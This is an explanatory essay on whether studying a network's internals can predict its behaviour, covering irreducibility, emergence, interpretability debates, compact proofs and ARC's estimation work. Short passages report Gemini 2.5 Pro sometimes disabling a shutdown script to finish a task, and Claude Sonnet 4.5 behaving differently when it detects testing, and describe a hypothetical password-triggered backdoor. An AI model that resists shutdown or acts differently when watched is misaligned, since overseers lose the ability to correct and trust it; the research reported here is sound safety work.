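### Does any shortcut beat running the system?

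A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its future state without going through all the steps in between. This idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence. The forum post *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) takes it from work on ecosystems by Beckage and colleagues and applies it to artificial general intelligence. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without waiting for it to get there, but ecologists usually can't do this for an ecosystem, because its species interact in so many ways, new niches appear, and nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter.

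According to the post, an advanced AI and its surroundings will probably be irreducible for the same reasons. If so, no shortcut can predict what the AI will do, including one that uses its components. The most efficient method is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it. How convincing this argument is depends on what one wants to predict.

A single forward pass, the calculation that leads from a prompt to the probabilities of the next token, has a fixed length. A model with 96 layers finishes after 96 layers whatever the prompt. Running it takes little compute, so for any one prompt it hardly matters whether a shortcut exists. Sometimes there is one; if a model gives the same answers without a certain layer, people can skip that layer's calculations. Predicting the network's behaviour on every prompt is harder because there are so many prompts. Someone could build a network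 that behaves normally unless the prompt contains a password, and that checks the password with a cryptographic function nobody knows how to reverse. Neither running the network nor studying its weights would reveal the password in any reasonable time, but studying the weights might reveal the useful fact that the network checks for one.

When a model generates a long text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors in predicting its output build up. Suppose an explanation predicts each token correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its chance of predicting an entire thousand-token answer correctly is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Even a second copy of the model would usually write something different, because the tokens are sampled at random.

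People rarely need to predict a model's exact text. If a model is reliable at multiplication, someone can use a pocket calculator to predict that its working for 348 × 27 will end in 9,396, with far less computation than the model uses. Or suppose a model is asked to follow the R-pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life, for 1,103 steps, and makes no mistakes. There may be no way to skip the steps, but an ordinary computer program can run them with much less computation than a language model. The irreducibility here comes from the Game of Life, not from the network. Both predictions depend on knowing that the model is reliable, which people could learn from tests or perhaps from studying its mechanisms.

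The argument is strongest for an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser. Its behaviour depends on web pages, customers and other programs, none of which are in its weights. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic work won't precisely predict all the effects of a model in society. But testers can't run the agent in the exact environment it will face either, because they don't know what future web pages will contain. They have to use an imitation, so they also depend on a simplified picture of the world.

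Running an agent can also be dangerous. Erik, a commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability*, asked how an experiment could show whether a model would turn on people without giving it the chance to. He also pointed out that someone with a rough idea of how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, but not its moves. Another commenter, Beth, objected that the post's argument would also rule out predicting people, who predict one another quite well from goals and habits. The post's author agreed, but replied that predictions of an AI's intentions from its internals would rest on assumptions that might not hold in a new environment. That is a reason for caution, but another commenter noted that no science outside fundamental physics can guarantee its predictions in new conditions. Sciences without that guarantee vary in how well they predict, with chemistry often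 doing well and ecology often doing badly.

The post also uses the Human Brain Project as a warning, arguing that the $1.6 billion project failed because brains are irreducible. That explanation seems wrong to me.

The project was trying to build a simulation, and irreducibility only rules out predicting a system's behaviour without simulating it. A likelier obstacle is that neuroscientists can't record all the connections and signals in a brain, whereas AI researchers can read every weight and activation in a network and repeat any experiment on an identical copy.

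Even where the details are irreducible, averages may be predictable, because independent variations tend to cancel. Beckage and colleagues give the example of a forest, where ecologists may be unable to say which tree will fill a particular gap but can roughly predict the mix of species. If $N$ independent quantities each have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For example, although each toss of a fair coin is unpredictable, the share of heads in a million tosses has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points.

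This depends on the variations being nearly independent. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

If coin tosses have a correlation of just 0.01 with each other, the uncertainty in the proportion of heads among a million tosses rises from 0.05 to 5 percentage points, and further tosses barely reduce it. Conversations with a language model are also correlated, because they all use the same weights, and a trick that spreads online can affect thousands of them in a day. Even where an average is predictable, studying the components helps only if it predicts that average better than sampling conversations does.

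### A simpler description inside the network

Temperature and pressure work well for predicting how a gas behaves without tracking its molecules. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, treat the existence of such variables as the minimum requirement for emergence. On their account, a system has emergent properties when its parts become organised in a way that allows a shorter description, which predicts what the system will do without the underlying details. An engineer, for instance, can calculate how water flows through a pipe without following any molecules. Emergence in their sense makes prediction easier, whereas in Bedau's sense it means there is no easier way to predict the system's behaviour than to simulate it.

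They list five conditions, and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same kind leads to a new organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation allows a new description.
- Compression: the system uses condensed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
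- Novel bases: the system finds a new "alphabet" of basic elements and encodes regularities with it.
- Generalization: abilities that come from one task also help with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of complexity. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour by following simple rules, as molecules do in a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model absorbs complexity from its environment. Training adjusts each weight of a language model individually, so it may have built an ability piece by piece, without any simpler organisation, and that ability would look the same from the outside as an emergent one. They conclude that good performance, or even a sudden jump in performance, can't establish that a language model has emergent abilities. Researchers also have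 to find a simpler description of the model's internal workings.

Two models could both add three-digit numbers without error, one by memorising all 810,000 sums and the other by adding column by column and carrying the one. They would get the same score, but only the second has an internal variable, the carry, from which someone could predict how it would handle four-digit numbers.

The closest real example of compression that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, although it had never been shown the board. Krakauer and colleagues call this only a possible example. They consider the evidence weak that the representation causes the model's moves, and another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics".

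Their demand for internal evidence is reasonable as a test of emergence, but prediction doesn't always require such evidence. They praise folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, as a successful theory of this kind, and people used it for thousands of years before anyone had seen a neuron. Internal evidence helps us know when such a theory will fail. Someone who has only seen the two models add three-digit numbers can't tell which will fail at four digits unless she thinks to test them on four-digit numbers.

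The distinction between the two kinds of emergence also weakens the comparison with weather. Averages over molecules of the same gas are so informative because the molecules are interchangeable, whereas a network's weights are not: exchanging two of them in the exclusive-or network stopped it from working. A language model may still have useful high-level variables, but the success of meteorology doesn't guarantee that it does.

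### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025, interpretability researchers disagreed publicly about how much understanding to aim for. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. In the team's view, a network has some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind its behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". It thinks nearly all the field's successes came from the legible part. The team now prefers to test claimed understanding on a task with a clear result, even one as simple as predicting the effect of a particular change to the model.

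The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* emphasises that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. Very partial understanding was therefore enough to expose a problem, but not to predict the 8% rate. The work began with someone wondering what such a change would do. Nanda's team also considers it possible, though unlikely, that the direction contained something related to misalignment,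 in which case subtracting it partly caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal.

Some of the team's predictions failed. It expected classifiers based on sparse autoencoders to perform better than other classifiers on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't. In another project, the team predicted a model's behaviour without studying its components. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its task. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that the prompt left unclear which instruction took priority, and predicted that a clearer prompt would stop the model from disabling the script. With that prompt, it always complied.

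Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares a fix that works for unknown reasons to getting broken software to run by changing settings at random. Such a fix may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. People who understand why a fix works can better predict which changes would break it. Future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, so Gao thinks this understanding is worth more than a collection of fixes.

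As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. The first, from 2022, explained a simple behaviour with over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the feedforward blocks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Gao says they can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

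These models are not the ones people use, however, and making the weights sparser also makes a model less capable. Gao guesses that the methods could be extended to existing models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and claims success only for simple behaviours. Gao says every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding he and his colleagues can think of, so nobody has yet been able to check whether a full explanation would give the warnings he hopes for.

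A commenter on Gao's post doubted that a full explanation is possible, arguing that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in the model could change the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than other methods. Gao could accept that certainty is out of reach and still hold that deeper explanations give better warnings.

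The two sides mostly agree that partial understanding can identify the main causes of a behaviour and suggest useful changes, but they disagree about what it misses. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda from July 2025, wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", if they also use other techniques. That is plausible if the gaps are random, because another technique may catch what this one misses. If the gaps are concentrated in unusual situations, the objection about edge cases fully applies.

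### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, but there are others that experiments can't settle. Whether to call the carry in an addition model "emergent" is a choice of words, and how many people should work on circuits depends partly on how soon one expects dangerous AI.

One question is whether circuits or high-level patterns better predict a model's behaviour. Researchers could give one group a circuit-level account of a model, another a set of directions in the model's activations for traits like honesty, and a third only transcripts. Each group would write down what it expects the model to do on unfamiliar prompts before anyone runs them. If the second group predicted better than the third but the first did not, that would support Hendrycks and Hiscott. If the first group did best, especially at finding rare, deliberately planted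 flaws, that would support Amodei's view and that of Kästner and Crook.

If someone predicted a property of an agent's behaviour as accurately as by running the agent, but with less computation, that single success would show that the property is not irreducible. Failure to find such a shortcut would show much less, as with the R-pentomino.

Researchers can test Krakauer and colleagues' condition for emergence by intervening on a proposed variable. In an addition model, for example, changing the carry should change the answer to match, while changing other activations without altering the carry or the digits should leave the answer the same.

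Researchers could test Gao's claim by collecting fixes that work on a current model and asking people who understand the mechanisms to predict which ones will survive another round of training. A second group would make the same predictions knowing only that the fixes work now. If both groups did equally well, full understanding would add little to this kind of prediction. The experiment is currently feasible only for small models and simple behaviours, because larger models and more complex behaviours have not been explained completely enough.

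## Mathematical evidence: computing behaviour from the weights

When a network is small and its task has an exact definition, researchers can measure how much an explanation predicts. They calculate the network's accuracy or average output from its weights, then compare the result and the computation required with those from running the network. So far this works for a few very small trained networks and some larger untrained ones.

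### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward block. Their average accuracy across all possible sequences is 99.92%.

There are $64^4$ sequences, or about 17 million, so running a model on all of them proves how accurate it is. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations but no understanding of how the model works. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs, requiring less computation, that a model is right on at least a certain share of sequences. They first worked out how the models do the task. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next lower integer, and it copies what it attends to into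 the answer. The order of the numbers has little effect. With the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the model outputs 50.

Knowing how the calculation is structured reduces the number of sequences to check. The head's output is a weighted average over the four numbers, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model closer to a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it filled every spare place. In the example, it is enough to check that the model still outputs 50 when two 12s or two 31s replace the 12 and 31. A proof therefore only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers, in the worst possible order. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

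Proofs that need even less computation use two numbers at a time. They treat quantities that depend on each other as if they were separate and assume the worst case for each, even when those worst cases can't occur together. Splitting a quantity into its average and a small remainder, and assuming the worst case only for the remainder, greatly improves the guarantee with almost no extra computation.

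| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time, averages split off | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, averages not split off | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Some of the other cheap proofs guarantee less than a thousandth of one percent.

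The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Gross and colleagues' explanation implies that the head ranks the 64 numbers the same way whichever number comes last in the sequence. This is nearly true of all 151 models, and the models that fit it better tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to test mechanistic explanations in general, with the guarantee measuring accuracy and the length of the proof measuring simplicity.

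Sampling predicts average performance much better than the proofs do. Five thousand random sequences would estimate the 99.92% accuracy with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. The proofs instead provide certainty and measure how much of a model's accuracy an explanation accounts for. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs didn't teach them anything qualitatively new about the models.

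The main obstacle to extending the method is that small errors accumulate. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its single strongest pattern, which introduced a small error in each. These errors stay small in the real product, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine unless there is a reason to rule it out. That allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

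Worst-case error bounds can grow quickly from layer to layer. Suppose each of 256 neurons has an error of size $e$, and a neuron in the next layer adds up their outputs with weights of $+1/16$ or $-1/16$ chosen at random. The errors mostly cancel, and their weighted sum is typically about $e$. In the worst case, the weighted errors all have the same sign and add up to $256e/16=16e$. A proof that assumes the worst case at every layer gives an error bound of $16^4e$ after four layers, or about 65,000 times $e$, although the real error may still be about $e$.

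Gross and colleagues suspect that often the only short explanation for why such errors cancel is that noise usually cancels. They suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating what is typical.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, works on estimates of this kind. A mechanistic estimate is a number describing a network's behaviour, deduced from its weights rather than generalised from sampled runs. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network with possible outputs 0 and 1 nearly always outputs 0, but it then outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that somebody tries. Someone generalising from the sample would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone reasoning mechanistically may correct the estimate only for those hundred inputs until she finds a reason why the network should also output 1 on the others.

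Finding the reason can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

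ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that such methods can always do at least as well as sampling, has a more exact form. Write $M(x)$ for the network's output on a random input $x$, and $G$ for the estimate of its average. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there should be a mechanistic method that takes about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times and achieves

$$\left(G-\mathbb{E}[M(x)]\right)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

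The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the method has to be as accurate as averaging 10,000 runs. The method may use an explanation of the network, provided the explanation isn't much longer than the list of weights.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for a range of questions about the network and to be accurate on average when the question is chosen at random. A good explanation might also exist without anyone being able to find it, so another version of the principle requires that an algorithm can build the explanation while the network is training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

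ARC's reason for believing the conjecture is roughly that a result too large to be luck must have a cause. Take a circuit with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, for which a simple calculation suggests that half of all inputs produce a 1. The true figure is 49%, and about 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps parts of the circuit share inputs, in which case an explanation can include this and the calculation can allow for it. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to produce a 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, in which case one can try them all. The intuition is plausible, but these two cases don't prove the conjecture, which isn't yet precise enough to prove because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

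ARC judges an estimate in two ways. It compares the estimate's squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. It also uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck remains unexplained. An event with a probability of $1/2^k$ has $k$ bits of surprise, so ten fair coin tosses that all land heads have ten bits. If a model chooses among ten options, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without examining it, but an actual accuracy of 95% would then be extremely surprising. A better estimate leaves less surprise but also adds some, because every fact it uses about the weights might have been otherwise. If a weight was equally likely to be positive or negative, finding that it is positive adds one bit.

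ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. A long list of coincidences therefore doesn't count as an explanation, even if it leads to the right number. ARC considers full understanding generally harder than matching sampling.

### AlgZoo: three networks that find the second-largest number

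ARC's *AlgZoo* applies both standards to a collection of tiny trained networks, the largest of which has 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent longest on those that take a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which take in one number at a time and update the same set of hidden neurons after each. If $h$ holds the values of the hidden neurons and $x$ is the next number, the update is

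$$h\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+wx)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $w$ a list of them. After the last number, another matrix turns $h$ into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The test inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has ten parameters and two hidden neurons. It takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC looked at the difference between the network's two scores. The plane with axes $x_0$ and $x_1$ divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge the difference is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$ for some positive $a_0$ and $a_1$. In four of the wedges the network is always right. The other two contain the line $x_0=x_1$, where the correct answer changes. In these two wedges, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are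 equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer very close to that line.

The error rate follows from the angles of these two wedges. Each wedge lies between the line where the network switches and the line where it should switch, and spans 1/4,096 of a radian. Together they span 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full circle is $2\pi$ radians. Inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the network is wrong on about one input in 13,000 ($2\pi\times 2{,}048$). This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Getting as good an estimate from random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

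The analysis also shows that the mistakes come from pairs of numbers with the same sign that differ by less than about 0.05%, and this holds for pairs nobody has tried.

ARC puts the total surprise at about 40 bits. The signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them account for 14 bits, the comparison of $a_0$ with $a_1$ in the four easy wedges for another 4, and their near-equality in the other two wedges for about 22. Since that near-equality probably took optimization to reach, ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimization, and it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The analysis also suggested how to build a perfect version by hand. If every weight is 1 or −1 with the right sign, one neuron ends up with any amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_0$, and the other with any amount by which $x_0$ exceeds $x_1$.

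The next network has 32 parameters and four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region one by one is already too laborious to count as an adequate explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many regions together. Its estimates are about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. It was again able to build a better version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

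The third network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can say what several of its neurons do but can't calculate its accuracy from the weights.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep a running record of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the old value of neuron 2 plus the old value of neuron 4, which gives the largest number before the latest one arrived. Neuron 4 takes the amount by which the latest number beats that record, or zero if it doesn't. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on these two. Suppose the list is 0.3, 1.1, −0.4, 0.6, 0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 1.9, 0.8, 1.4. After the last number, the five neurons would have approximately these values:

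| Neuron | What its value represents | Value for this list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number, leaving out the last | 1.9 |
| 4 | How far the last number exceeds all earlier ones | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number minus the last | 0.5 |
| 6 | The same, but leaving out the ninth number | 0.5 |
| 1 | The same, but leaving out the eighth number | 0 |

(If every number in question is negative, the "largest" counts as zero.)

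Anyone who knows what these neurons represent can read the right answer from them. Leaving out the eighth number lowers the value from 0.5 to 0, so the eighth number was the largest. The largest of the remaining numbers equals the last, so the last number is the second-largest. Exchanging the 1.9 with the 0.6 puts the largest number fourth, and neurons 7, 6 and 1 then all have the value 0.5. The five neurons still show that the largest number is 1.9, but they no longer show where it is or which number is the second-largest. The answer then has to come from the other eleven neurons.

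Most of those eleven neurons have many strong connections, and ARC hasn't worked out what they do. It extended the idea behind the other five to design its own network, which computes the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn and is right 99% of the time. But that design needs 22 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 to any of them. ARC also treats some weights as exactly 1 or 0 when they are only close to those values, and it hasn't worked out the effect of these approximations. So it knows a good method for the task and knows that part of the trained network resembles this method, but it cannot deduce that the trained network fails on 4.7% of lists instead of 1% or 20%. Running the network on ten thousand random lists would measure the failure rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

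ARC says it would be a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and invites other researchers to try. A single close estimate might be luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and testing the method on all the resulting networks. The accuracy isn't necessarily computationally irreducible, but so far a correct account of five of the 16 neurons has not led to a usable forecast of the whole network's behaviour.

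Large language models can easily do this kind of task, and ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand them fully should first be able to understand the models in AlgZoo. Researchers had already tried to fully understand other networks, such as one that does modular addition, but ARC thinks the field is not close to fully understanding the AlgZoo models. This difficulty may not extrapolate directly to larger networks, partly because a network with 16 neurons has no room for the tidy 22-neuron solution. A larger network might do the same task in a way that is easier to follow.

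### From one layer to the next

Because trained networks are difficult to analyse, ARC began with networks whose weights are still random, as they are just before training. It hopes to work out later how an estimate should change with each step of training. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of layers of neurons and have no attention heads. The inputs are again independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and ARC aims to find the average output of one particular network from its weights.

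The first layer is easy. Before the ReLU, each neuron has a value $z$, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and here its mean is 0 and its variance $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Only positive values get through the ReLU, so the average output is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)]=\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big[-\sigma^2e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}\Big]_0^\infty=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

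For example, a neuron with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has $\sigma=\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$, so we can calculate its average output exactly without running the network, and it is about 0.2.

In the second layer, the averages of the first are no longer enough. Take two first-layer neurons with $\sigma=1$, whose values before the ReLU are $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a second-layer neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big)$$

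Both first-layer neurons have an average output of 0.40, so the difference between them averages zero. But the average output of the second-layer neuron depends on how $z_1$ and $z_2$ are related:

- If they are always equal, the difference is always zero, and the average output is 0.
- If they are independent, the average output is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.28.
- If one is always the negative of the other, the difference is exactly $z_1$, and the average output is 0.40.

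Knowing each first-layer neuron's average behaviour perfectly is therefore not enough to predict the second layer. The calculation must also include the correlations between neurons, such as the one between $z_1$ and $z_2$. These correlations also follow from the weights, but a layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs.

There is a formula for passing correlations through a ReLU. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their outputs is

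$$\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\dots$$

In a random network with 256 neurons in each layer, a typical correlation is about 1/16, so the first term is about 0.016 and the second is about 0.0003. A few terms are enough for any one pair.

The formula assumes normal distributions, but the values are no longer exactly normal after the first ReLU. Describing how they differ from a normal distribution requires quantities that involve three neurons at a time, and then four. With 256 neurons, there are about 2.8 million combinations of three. Errors in each layer also carry over to the next.

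### Wide networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry this calculation through to the output. They describe each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. Their algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and updates them at each layer, up to a chosen order, to produce an estimate of the average output.

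The order in which to look for the important terms wasn't obvious. Covariances between different neurons shrink as a network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron doesn't, so terms that include the same neuron more than once need more careful treatment. When Wu and colleagues left out this treatment and one other correction, their error stopped shrinking with width.

For a network with $n$ neurons in each layer, one run takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, because every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Sampling to an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$. The proof applies as $n$ grows while the number of layers stays fixed, for errors of about $1/n$ or smaller, and for networks with polynomials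 in place of ReLU. It does not establish how wide a real network has to be before the algorithm is faster than sampling.

They tested this with ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, their best algorithms did about 1,000 times better than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, they did roughly 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the version that tracks cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. They conjecture that for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ and cumulants up to order $K$, the squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, which rises with depth and falls with width. Counting arithmetic operations also favours the new algorithms more than measuring running time would. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* mentions that they often take longer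 than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

The algorithms did best on rare outputs, where sampling is weakest. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks so that each output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability of an unusual event. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm had a relative error of under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it outperformed all the alternatives they tried until the probability was close to one in 57 million. For this kind of network, analysing the weights can predict behaviour that a tester would almost certainly never see.

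A network with random weights has no abilities, and it is predictable because its weights are random. Each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so the totals are close to normal and a few statistics describe them well, much as they do for a gas. But training can make specific combinations of three, four or more neurons important, and an algorithm that tracks only the lowest-order statistics would miss them. ARC suspects that the algorithm would then need "advice" about which combinations to follow, updated at every step of training. It has made some progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, but hasn't solved even that case.

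Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights stop being random. The estimates also need a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the questions people ask a chatbot. If the matching sampling principle is right, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, but current methods are very far from doing this.

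### Deeper networks: the White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these algorithms. ARC acknowledged in its announcement that its methods "break down as the depth grows". Entrants write a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

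The first main phase began in June. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), this phase kept the width at 256, raised the number of layers from 8 to 32, and set a budget of $2.72\times10^{11}$ operations per network. That is enough to run a network normally about 65,000 times.

Structured sampling did well at this depth. Random inputs cluster by chance in some directions and leave gaps in others, so several entrants replaced them with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly through the 256-dimensional space, using a mathematical construction called the Kerdock code. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, one of them, skye_nygaard (2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than that of plain sampling. These programs still run the network, but many also use the weights to reduce computation, for example by skipping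 neurons that almost always output zero.

A participant, jamesrahenry (2026), compiled the fullest comparison of the entries, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, with help from a language model and without independent review. It describes SSC, an analytic estimator from Team Puffi that adds a compressed version of the fourth order to Wu and colleagues' third-order algorithm. On the same set of test networks, SSC had 77% less squared error at layer 32 than the third-order algorithm. Its squared error was still 7.94 times that of structured sampling, which makes its typical error about 2.8 times as large. The 7.94 figure appears to come from Team Puffi itself rather than from a rival.

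The comparison may not give SSC and sampling equal computation. The census lists SSC at about half a billion counted operations per network, enough for only about 120 ordinary runs. If that figure covers the whole calculation, SSC could still be the better choice when very little computation is available, and sampling better when there is more.

The two approaches also work together. In another entry, Team Puffi used an analytic description of the first nine layers to correct estimates from structured sampling. This reduced the squared error by about 18% on average and improved the estimate for 34 of 50 networks. Partial knowledge of how the early layers behave therefore improved the prediction for the last layer, even though the team couldn't analyse that layer as accurately.

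The census also gives some support to Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth. The measured error grew as the number of layers raised to the power of 2.69 for the third-order algorithm and 4.13 for the fourth-order one, close to the conjectured exponents of 3 and 4. At 32 layers, the higher orders that make the method so accurate in shallow networks deteriorate fastest.

These results are provisional. When jamesrahenry wrote on 18 August, AIcrowd had removed two entries with errors too small for any published technique to explain, and hadn't yet announced scores on networks hidden from entrants. AIcrowd will decide the final ranking by running each team's chosen program on a fresh set of networks after the second phase. There is a separate prize for algorithmic ideas, for which ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

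The second phase may suit analytic methods better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets the width at 1,024 and the depth at 16, with submissions open until 17 October 2026. The ratio of depth to width is therefore 1 to 64, down from 1 to 8 in the first phase. Wu and colleagues beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers and the same 1 to 64 ratio. If their conjecture is right, analytic estimates should be far more accurate on the second-phase networks than they were at 32 layers.

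## Structural evidence: how distributed and non-modular networks are

A whole is easiest to predict from its parts when the parts barely affect one another. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and co-founder of AI research, illustrated this with a building. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours, but between rooms in days. You can ignore the other rooms when predicting a room's temperature an hour from now, but to predict it several days from now, you need the average temperature of each of the other rooms, though not of every cubicle.

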